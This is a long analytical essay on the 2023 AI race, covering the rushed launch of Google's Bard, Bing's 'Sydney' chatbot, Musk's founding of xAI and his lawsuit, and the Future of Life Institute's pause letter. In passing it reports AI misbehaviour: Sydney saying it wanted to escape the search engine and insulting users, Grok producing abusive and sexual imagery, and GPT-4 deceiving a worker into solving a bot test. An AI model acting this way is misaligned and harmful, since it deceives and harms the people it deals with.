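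This is stronger evidence of a race dynamic than any launch date, because within weeks of a rival's release, a manager responsible for safety standards proposed lowering one of them so that Google could release its own products sooner. Google kept the standard whose failure would probably cause the most public anger and relaxed one whose failures are harder for a single user to notice, roughly as one would expect from a company that invests in safety because of customers and courts. But this was one meeting at one company, and neither standard concerns the catastrophic risks in the mathematical models.

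Pichai announced Bard on February 6. It ran on LaMDA, Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey*, so the main change since the previous summer was Google's willingness to release its technology. A promotional video then showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken years earlier with another telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value.

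Google's haste is often blamed for the fall in its share price, and Dataconomy (2023) notes that some shareholders were also worried that the company was falling behind Microsoft. Investors who sold because of that worry gave Google a reason to rush more, even as those who sold because of the error were punishing it for rushing.

Google's staff saw worse faults than the one in the video. One tester wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another wrote that its answers on scuba diving could cause death or serious injury. In February an employee posted an internal message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had written that Bard was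 not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

Google opened access to Bard on March 21, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called it "an early experiment".

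Google's safety staff was already weak when ChatGPT launched. The company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021. Most of its ethics reviews were voluntary outside a few sensitive areas, and one former employee said that managers had discouraged work on fairness as a distraction from "real work". ChatGPT's success put pressure on the safety staff, but a stronger staff might have won a longer delay. Pichai denied that Google and Microsoft were in an AI race, according to The Hindu.

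### Microsoft's chatbot was older than the race

Microsoft's actions are harder to explain as a reaction to ChatGPT. It had already invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021 when it invested again in January 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft did not confirm a press report that it was investing $10 billion this time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Officially Extends Partnership With OpenAI*. ChatGPT's popularity may still have made the deal larger or quicker.

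Microsoft presented the new Bing a day after Google announced Bard, but it cannot have built the product in response, because a day is too short. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. The company did want Google to react, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, hoped people would know that "we made them dance".

Microsoft first gave the new Bing to a limited group of users. Some soon found that long conversations could turn strange or hostile. Fortune (2023) recounted an exchange in which the chatbot told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him. The chatbot called itself Sydney, its internal code name at Microsoft. According to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*, Microsoft then limited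 users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. It later loosened the limits.

Microsoft had received warnings about its Bing chatbot before releasing it. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user in India posted on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative seemed not to understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first said that there had been no negative feedback of this kind, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI had also reportedly warned Microsoft about the chatbot. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the possible harms before release, but their review did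 not prevent behaviour that some test users had already seen.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. AIChief reported that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the model posed no significant risk but that companies should set strong precedents before the technology becomes more powerful.

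The hostile replies in India came before ChatGPT, so competition with it cannot have caused the fault. Competition might explain why Microsoft did not find and fix the fault in the eleven weeks between the forum post and the new Bing, but carelessness would explain that just as well. The evidence that competition affected Google is much stronger because employees there described a change in the rules and the reason for it.

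In March, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day. OpenAI had been testing GPT-4 for about six months, since before ChatGPT came out, so its release was hardly a response to Bard. Anthropic has said that Claude's release depended on ChatGPT's, but the shared date isn't evidence that either company was responding to the other that week. Musk had reportedly begun recruiting researchers in February to build a rival to ChatGPT.

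### Finding faults in public

One can also see these months as a success for early release. ChatGPT gave millions of people a product they wanted. The documented harms were wrong answers, some alarmed users and a fall in one company's share price. Users exposed Bing's behaviour within two weeks, and Microsoft quickly limited it. Google then launched Bard with a cap on the number of exchanges in a dialogue. Google did not say that it took this idea from Microsoft's trouble, but if it did, it was learning from a rival's release, as the firms do in Choi and colleagues' model. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager, also saw good changes at Google after OpenAI forced it to act.

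This is a reasonable defence of releasing a chatbot that mostly produces text, particularly one that its maker can restrict or switch off within hours. It is a weaker defence of how Microsoft tested Bing, because users in India had already found the fault in a smaller trial, and Microsoft could have learned of it by reading their complaints. The wider release added newspaper coverage that the company could not ignore.

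Learning from public use also works only for faults that users notice and that do little damage before the company can fix them. Bias is hard for users to notice because each sees only their own conversations, and Google considered relaxing its standard for bias. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how people would use and misuse them. The episode did not test the risk of catastrophe, so it offers little reassurance about more capable models.

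The companies were also wrong to fear that they could not recover from a late start. Within three years of ChatGPT's launch, the lead had changed many times, and Google and Anthropic, which had both held back their chatbots, had caught up with OpenAI.

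## Musk's 2023 plans for a ChatGPT rival and an AI product for Twitter

Google and Microsoft already had technology they could use to respond to ChatGPT, but Elon Musk had to start almost from nothing. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and had no frontier model, though he had bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Between February and April 2023, four news organisations reported that he was building a competitor to OpenAI. Their reports relied mostly on unnamed sources and did not make clear whether he had one project or two.

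### What the reporters knew

The technology news site The Information published the first report on February 27, writing that Musk had approached AI researchers in the preceding weeks about forming a laboratory to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had heard about the conversations. It also interviewed Igor Babuschkin, a former DeepMind researcher whom Musk wanted to lead the work.

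Babuschkin had not officially signed on, and there was no concrete plan for a particular product, according to a Reuters story in TechCentral that summarized the report. Reuters could not immediately reach Musk or Babuschkin, so it repeated the report without confirming it.

The Information connected the plan to Musk's complaint that OpenAI was making its models "woke". In December 2022, Musk warned in a reply to a tweet by Sam Altman that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. In February he called it "concerning" that ChatGPT would not use a racial slur even in a hypothetical scenario (Prakash, 2023, *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*). The reporters inferred that Musk's chatbot would have fewer restrictions. Babuschkin denied that this was the objective and said the goal was better reasoning and "factualness".

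In April, Business Insider reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in AI) for a project at Twitter. Digital Trends attributed the report to two people with knowledge of the purchase. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, one source reasoned that Twitter would hardly spend so much on GPUs for anything except AI. By then Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss, another researcher from DeepMind, had joined. They were working on a large language model that Twitter would train on its own posts. Business Insider suggested that the model could improve Twitter's search or help rebuild its advertising business, but did not know which use Musk had in mind.

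Later that week, two newspapers described a separate company. The Wall Street Journal first reported a Nevada business filing for X.AI Corp., according to The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023). The filing named Musk as the only director and Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, as secretary. It authorised 100 million shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with Musk's plans, reported that he was hiring researchers and engineers for a rival to OpenAI and asking investors in SpaceX and Tesla for money. He had also acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, according to Transport Topics' *Elon Musk Plans Startup to Rival OpenAI, Report Says*.

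The Nevada filing was the best evidence in any of these reports because other journalists could obtain and check it. But anyone can register a company quickly, and the filing proved only that this one existed, not what it would make.

### From "TruthGPT" to Grok

Musk confirmed in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, recorded on April 13, that he planned to build a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT. In the same interview he warned that AI was a danger to humanity and claimed that ChatGPT had a liberal bias, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He connected his plan to the danger by arguing that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. This argument is weak, because biologists understand laboratory mice very well and still harm them in experiments.

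Musk did not keep the name TruthGPT. On July 12, 2023, he announced xAI, whose founding team included Babuschkin and Kroiss. The company said it was separate from X Corp., which by then owned Twitter, but would work closely with X Corp. and Tesla.

In early November xAI introduced its chatbot, Grok, first to a small group of testers and then to people who paid for the most expensive subscription to X, as Musk had renamed Twitter in July. xAI called Grok an early product, trained for two months, and promised that it would answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused. In xAI's own tests, Grok did better than the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and worse than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost eight months earlier.

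### How the reports held up

| Report | What it said | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Information | Musk wants Babuschkin to lead a new laboratory | Babuschkin helped to found xAI |
| The Information, quoting Babuschkin | Fewer safeguards are not the objective | xAI advertised Grok as answering questions that others refuse |
| Business Insider | Twitter is building a language model | xAI built the model, and X sold access to it |
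| Business Insider | The model might serve search or advertising | It first appeared as a chatbot for subscribers |
| The Wall Street Journal | Musk has set up X.AI Corp. | The public filing confirms it |
| Financial Times | Musk is planning a start-up to rival OpenAI | He announced xAI three months later |

The reporters were right about the most important point, that Musk was building a direct competitor to OpenAI. Babuschkin may have been sincere about the project's aims, since it barely existed and he had not yet joined it. But the reporters' guess, based on Musk's tweets, turned out to be closer to the product than Babuschkin's denial, even though he was about to help build it.

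It is less clear who owned the chips. Business Insider reported that Musk had bought them for Twitter, but DatacenterDynamics pointed out that it was unclear whether Musk or the company had paid. The Financial Times then reported that thousands of processors were for the start-up, and these could well be the same chips. The estimated price of "tens of millions of dollars" for 10,000 GPUs is also odd, because it means less than $10,000 each, which was cheap for the best data-centre chips of the time.

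Documents that Mathews (2025) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act for *Elon Musk's xAI is buying equipment* show that in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's launch, X planned to buy AI equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It asked a development agency in Fulton County, Georgia, for a tax break on housing the equipment in an Atlanta data centre. xAI joined these talks only in 2024. The final agreement, from December of that year, covered $700 million of equipment bought by X and xAI. According to CNBC, Musk had also asked Nvidia in the summer of 2023 to send X more than $500 million worth of GPUs reserved for Tesla. So X did own some of the hardware, although nobody has publicly traced the first 10,000 GPUs.

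The Twitter project and xAI were in practice one effort, split between two companies until xAI bought X in March 2025. Mathews recalled a report in The Verge that xAI's staff were X employees on paper, carried X laptops and could see X's code. In late 2024 the Financial Times reported that Musk had given X's investors a quarter of xAI's shares, which makes sense if xAI was using resources those investors had paid for.

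### What Twitter offered a new entrant

A language model stops learning about the world when its training ends, but Grok could look up recent posts on X to answer questions about the day's news. xAI also used X's data to train and fine-tune the model. Owning the network let Musk decide who else could have that data. Engadget reported that, a month after ChatGPT's launch, he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's "firehose", its full stream of posts. This was an attempt to hold back a rival and did not make anyone's AI safer. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 when it lost access, so the loss can have affected only later models.

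Twitter posts have drawbacks as training material because they are short and many are false or abusive. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist content. Musk replied that reading something racist does not make a person racist, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His reply has some merit, since every frontier developer trains on internet text that it would not want its model to repeat. But developers rely heavily on later training and safeguards to stop the model from repeating it, and Musk had complained about those at OpenAI.

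The second advantage was distribution. xAI could put Grok inside an app that people already opened every day, while most start-ups have to persuade people to try an unfamiliar product. X also had paying subscribers and a system for billing them, so it could offer Grok as a reason to subscribe or upgrade.

Musk's ownership of Twitter helped xAI less than one might expect, apparently because people choose a chatbot mostly for what it can do. ChatGPT had become popular without a social network behind it, and in April 2026 xAI still lagged behind OpenAI in user adoption, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026).

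Twitter could not offer much money. Musk had cut its staff heavily, and by March 2023 it was reportedly $70 million behind on payments to Amazon's cloud business. That is probably one reason Musk set up X.AI as a separate company, since investors interested in AI had little reason to also put money into a struggling social network.

### Which came first, the company or the pause letter

Musk and others signed an open letter, dated March 22, 2023, asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

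X.AI had existed for thirteen days by that date. The Verge obtained the Nevada filing in April 2023 and reported that Musk incorporated the company on March 9, and The Hill's *Elon Musk founds new artificial intelligence company called X.AI* gave the same date. However, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running account of the 2026 trial, says Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI. The filing is better evidence than the trial coverage, whose reporter may have been thinking of July, when Musk announced xAI publicly.

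Musk had been recruiting since February and had already registered the company when the letter appeared. This timing doesn't fit the more sympathetic story in which he asked everyone to stop and reluctantly entered the race himself when nobody did.

Savitt asked Musk at the trial why he had not disclosed the company when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it. Both points are true, but neither explains why he did not disclose a company that would benefit if its rivals stopped.

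A pause would have done X.AI little harm, whereas OpenAI would have had to stop work on its next model. X.AI had no model in training and could have spent the six months hiring people and installing chips. It could even have trained the first version of Grok within the letter's terms, because that model was weaker than GPT-4. Musk's signature is weak evidence that he feared AI or that he wanted OpenAI to wait, since either motive would have been a reason to sign.

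### The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He alleged that they had won his donations by promising a non-profit and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. The defendants denied this and argued that the lawsuit was really meant to help xAI compete, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and Musk was the first witness.

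On April 30 Musk acknowledged under questioning that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI," he added. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) described this as an admission that xAI had, to some extent, distilled OpenAI's models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger one. Validation can mean just using one model to check another's work. Musk's answer did not distinguish between the two, and it remains unclear how much of Grok's ability came from OpenAI.

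Distillation lets a latecomer copy part of the leader's progress without repeating all the work. This shrinks the leader's advantage, and in Armstrong's model, a smaller advantage makes the leader less careful when capabilities are public.

Earlier that day, before the jury came in, the lawyers had argued about the planned testimony of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted Russell to be able to mention the risk that AI could cause human extinction. "We all could die," Molo told the court. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that it was ironic that Musk, despite these risks, "is creating a company that's in the exact same space", according to Reuters. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported her words slightly differently, as "developing the same technology".

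According to the Associated Press story *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026), the judge said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands", but she kept the subject of extinction out of the trial because the case was about a charity's obligations. Her remarks were one well-informed observer's view of xAI, not a legal finding.

The jury rejected Musk's claims on May 18 because he had sued too late. It answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the deadline for suing, and did not rule on his allegations, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury's findings did not bind the judge, but she accepted them and said that substantial evidence supported them. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Musk was suing to help xAI. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would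 appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI over other matters. In June 2026 a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal its trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Another lawsuit accuses OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September on undisclosed terms, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

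### Safety, fewer restrictions or time to catch up

By Musk's own account, his motives long predate ChatGPT. He testified that OpenAI would not exist if Larry Page, a Google co-founder, had not called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. He also claimed to have warned President Obama about AI in 2015. When he lost confidence that OpenAI could be a counterweight to Google DeepMind, he tried to build one at Tesla, according to an email described in The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won’t be the first to get to AGI*. On this account, xAI was another attempt to build the counterweight he had wanted for years, and ChatGPT's success only made it more urgent.

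Musk's complaint about "woke" AI can also be read as a safety concern. Training a model to say things it has reason to think are false may teach it to deceive people, and a deceptive model is harder to supervise. This concern doesn't apply to a chatbot that declines to repeat a slur, because declining isn't lying. Most of the restrictions Musk objected to in 2023 were of this kind, so removing them would make a chatbot more permissive without making it more honest.

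OpenAI's lawyers suggested instead that Musk objects to a powerful AI company only when he does not control it. Axios wrote that Savitt's questions implied Musk's fears grew "whenever someone else had the wheel". Some evidence from outside the trial supports this. According to a Semafor report that Engadget summarised, Musk told Altman in 2018 that OpenAI was falling too far behind Google and proposed to run it himself. After the founders refused, he left and stopped funding it, although he had promised about $1 billion. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets.

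OpenAI had an obvious interest in making Musk look like a jealous competitor, so his choices at xAI are better evidence than its lawyers' account. Musk told the jury that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Savitt asked why he had not started another non-profit in the eight years since he left, and Musk answered, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it." This does not explain why he set up his next AI company for profit, though it may explain his anger. Possibly donations could not pay for the compute, as OpenAI had found, which would be a reasonable defence for both Musk and OpenAI.

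Musk had also criticised OpenAI for keeping its technology closed. When Savitt asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source, Musk said, "No, but it will."

Both accounts could be true. Musk could believe both that AI might kill everyone and that he is the person who should build it, in which case his sincerity would make him race harder. The armed truce that OpenAI's founders wanted with Google rested on a similar belief. Examples from 2023 of Musk giving up a commercial advantage for safety are hard to find, though one would have been the clearest way to tell the motives apart.

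### xAI's growth and Grok's safety record

xAI became much larger than the project of 2023. In 2024 it built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and then began a second one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. The 10,000 GPUs that Business Insider reported would have needed roughly a hundredth of that.

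In March 2025, xAI bought X, the social network that had helped to start it, in exchange for shares. SpaceX took over the combined business in February 2026. The AI company now appears in court as SpaceXAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Babuschkin had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm.

Grok has come close to the frontier but has not led it for long. Grok 4.5 brought xAI into the leading group in July 2026. In November, International Business Times UK reported that Musk had admitted the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake that model within two or three months. At the trial, he had testified that xAI probably would not be the first company to reach AGI.

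xAI's safety record is poor for a company whose founder warned about extinction. According to Axios, Grok has posted racist messages, created sexual images of real adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in public replies on X, and the next day xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card. These failures showed users and rivals that xAI was willing to release products whose behaviour it could not reliably control. They are different from the catastrophe Musk warned about, though, and a developer that is careless about offensive posts could still be careful about weapons.

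Musk seemed unfamiliar with safety-testing documents. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes similar documents, which it calls model cards. Musk also had to explain calling members of OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

### Whether the new entrant slowed the field

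xAI gave the United States a fifth frontier developer. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, with full enmity and no team knowing any capabilities, going from four teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%. The lawsuits suggest that enmity between Musk and OpenAI is well above zero.

Musk's plans probably had little effect on release dates in 2023. The first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, and there is no sign that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic hurried a model out because of it. They were already reacting to one another. By July 2026, though, xAI had become one of the companies a developer would watch when choosing a release date.

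Some of the resources xAI used would have gone into AI anyway. Its researchers came from other laboratories and could have stayed there or joined a rival. Nvidia's GPUs were scarce in 2023, so every chip X bought was unavailable to other developers. xAI may therefore have slowed its competitors slightly at first. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that spreading the same resources over more firms moves a larger share of them from safety to speed, so slower rivals would not necessarily have been safer. Musk later added to the total resources by raising new money and building data centres that might otherwise not exist.

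A safety-minded entrant could still slow the field by setting a standard others felt obliged to match. Nothing in xAI's record suggests it did this, since its rivals were already publishing system cards when it launched Grok 4 without one. If Musk had won his lawsuit, it might have slowed OpenAI by forcing it back under a non-profit and making it harder to raise money. That would have taken pressure off xAI and everyone else. Musk was again behind the leaders when he supported pacing in 2026.

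On balance, xAI has probably sped up AI development, negligibly in 2023 and more as its data centres have grown. The safety argument for founding it was weakest on the point that Musk conceded in court. If the first company to build AGI decides how things turn out, a careful company that comes third can protect people only if it persuades the first two to be careful as well.

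## The open letter of March 2023 asking for a six-month pause

Shortly after incorporating X.AI, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its president is Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded it with Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and dated it March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

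### The terms

| Question | The institute's request |
| --- | --- |
| Who should stop? | All AI laboratories, including "all key actors" |
| What should they stop? | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long? | At least six months, starting immediately |
| How would anyone check? | The pause should be "public and verifiable", by a method left open |
| What if companies did not agree quickly? | Governments should impose a moratorium |

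The proposed pause covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Developers could keep selling and refining their existing models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called on developers to help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of compute and make companies liable for harm.

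The letter cited OpenAI in support, which had written a month earlier that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. The institute wrote that this point had come.

### Signatories who did not expect a pause

More than 1,100 people had signed by March 29, when the press reported the letter. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) listed Bengio and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The letter had leaked before the Future of Life Institute was ready to check signatures, so pranksters were able to add some false names. By the end of the month the list included over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It had 31,810 names in August 2026. The heads of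 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose agreement mattered most, did not sign.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) covers early signatories' reasons for signing. The two MIT students emailed 143 people for a course paper, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not share the letter's fear of an apocalypse and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies.

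Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. But two of the letter's best-known supporters gave similar accounts. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises AI companies, said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would have preferred to stop companies from releasing models to about a hundred million people without outside review.

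### What developers did in the next six months

There is no public evidence that any frontier developer paused because of the letter. Mollman (2023) reports in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that an interviewer asked Sundar Pichai why he couldn't simply email Google's engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments. He was describing a prisoner's dilemma from one company's position. His answer gave a reason to doubt that other developers would join a pause, but the institute had asked all of them to stop at once, and he gave no reason for Google to refuse if the others agreed.

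Google announced a new language model, PaLM 2, on May 10 (Manyika and Dean, 2023, *Google Research at I/O 2023*). By then it had merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind. Google (2023) said the new unit's next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training" and that it would test Gemini rigorously for safety before release. The letter concerned training, so announcing PaLM 2 did not conflict with it, but training Gemini probably did.

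Anthropic was raising money to do the same. In early April TechCrunch obtained documents the company had prepared for investors. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best at the time, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It also predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" (AIwire, 2023). A company that believes this has a strong reason not to pause for six months.

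On May 23 Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $450M to build powerful but trustworthy AI systems* (2023). Google was among the investors. In September Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion more. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) concluded that the pause had been "more like a firing gun". That overstates the letter's effect, since Anthropic's plans, and probably Google's, predated it.

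In April, OpenAI chief Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo, and called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. On May 16 he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start training the model in the next six months. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported that he was still describing it as far off in June.

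If Altman was right about OpenAI's plans, the leading developer did roughly what the letter asked for about six months, without agreeing to anything. This was not a useful pause, because OpenAI had made no promise, outsiders could not check, and it could have started training the day a rival overtook it. OpenAI was also extending GPT-4 in ways that Altman said raised safety issues the letter had left out. Still, signing would have restricted OpenAI less than most people assumed, and the developers trying to catch up had the most to lose.

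### The objections and the replies

One of the most common objections to a pause is that it only helps developers who are behind, since they could have kept training up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short to catch up, and its *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) included an estimate that OpenAI had used roughly eight times as much compute for GPT-4 as Google had for the next largest model. OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 during those months, so its rivals had six months to catch up anyway. A pause would have given them no extra time and would have stopped them at GPT-4's level. The objection is stronger for the period after a pause, when several developers might have restarted from about the same place, in the kind of close race that makes the teams in Armstrong's model careless.

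The open letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. The Future of Life Institute therefore proposed limiting training compute as a proxy for capability. This was sensible because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips for months, which makes compute easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. Better algorithms would gradually let developers do more under the same limit, though probably not much more in six months.

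The pause faced larger practical difficulties. OpenAI had not published the compute it used for GPT-4, so its rivals did not know which training runs the pause would cover. To verify the pause, the institute wanted governments to monitor data centres and require chips that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. No government had such a system in March 2023 or could have built one within six months, so companies would have had to trust each other to comply.

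Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs Landing AI, thought that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that they should not try. He wrote that it would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent for governments to stop a technology they did not understand. Ng also pointed to useful new applications in education, health care and food, but developers could have kept building those with existing models.

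Many politicians thought China would carry on during a pause. "The world won't wait," Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the May hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Altman warned at the same hearing that regulation could slow American companies while China or somebody else moved faster. Tegmark called the problem "overhyped" and argued that the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to fear a company building something it could not control. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, added that China already required chatbots to pass an approval process, and that this showed governments could slow releases.

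Aguirre's example is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese company waiting for approval to release one model can train the next. A better reply is that six months was unlikely to put a Chinese developer ahead, given GPT-4's lead in compute. But the institute had asked for *at least* six months, and a longer pause would have depended more on China taking part.

Other critics thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that the harms had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" but about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to information and the environment. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that the letter fed the hype about AI and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. The institute answered that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported laws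 against existing ones. The letter also listed propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control, and its first reference was a paper by Bender.

Bender and Narayanan were right about the remedy, though. Halting work on models that did not yet exist would have done nothing about GPT-4 or Bard, which people were already using. The letter's requests that would have helped with present harms, such as liability and labels for AI-generated content, did not require a pause.

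Altman questioned what a six-month pause would achieve, asking senators, "Do we pause for another six?" He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training, "not a calendar clock pause". The Future of Life Institute also wanted shared, audited standards, which developers would write during the pause, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether training should stop while that happened.

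The institute gave a fuller answer on April 12, three weeks after the letter, when it published seven recommendations on outside audits, access to compute, national AI agencies, liability, model leaks, funding for safety research and standards for AI-generated content. It admitted that carrying them out would take longer than six months. Most were jobs for governments, so it remained unclear what the companies' own safety researchers would do differently.

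### Was there anything to learn from the models of 2023?

More than three years after the letter, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But he writes that pausing "made little sense back then", because the models could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study them to trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

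The comparison goes too far. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model, with some prompting, tricked a freelance worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. Researchers could have spent six months finding out what prompts produce such behaviour and whether training removes it. Microsoft had just learned from its users that it did not understand how its chatbot behaved in long conversations. Anthropic had thought the first Claude worth studying, and when it announced its $450 million in funding, it said its team was working on techniques to make AI systems follow instructions more precisely and be more transparent about their limitations.

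But most of this research could go on while the next model was in training. A pause would have added a few months of study before stronger models arrived, and Amodei is probably right that researchers learn far more from a month with the models of 2026 than they could have from a month with GPT-4. Some of the gain would also have disappeared afterwards. Chips and algorithms would have kept improving during the pause, so the first training runs after it could have been larger than the ones it stopped.

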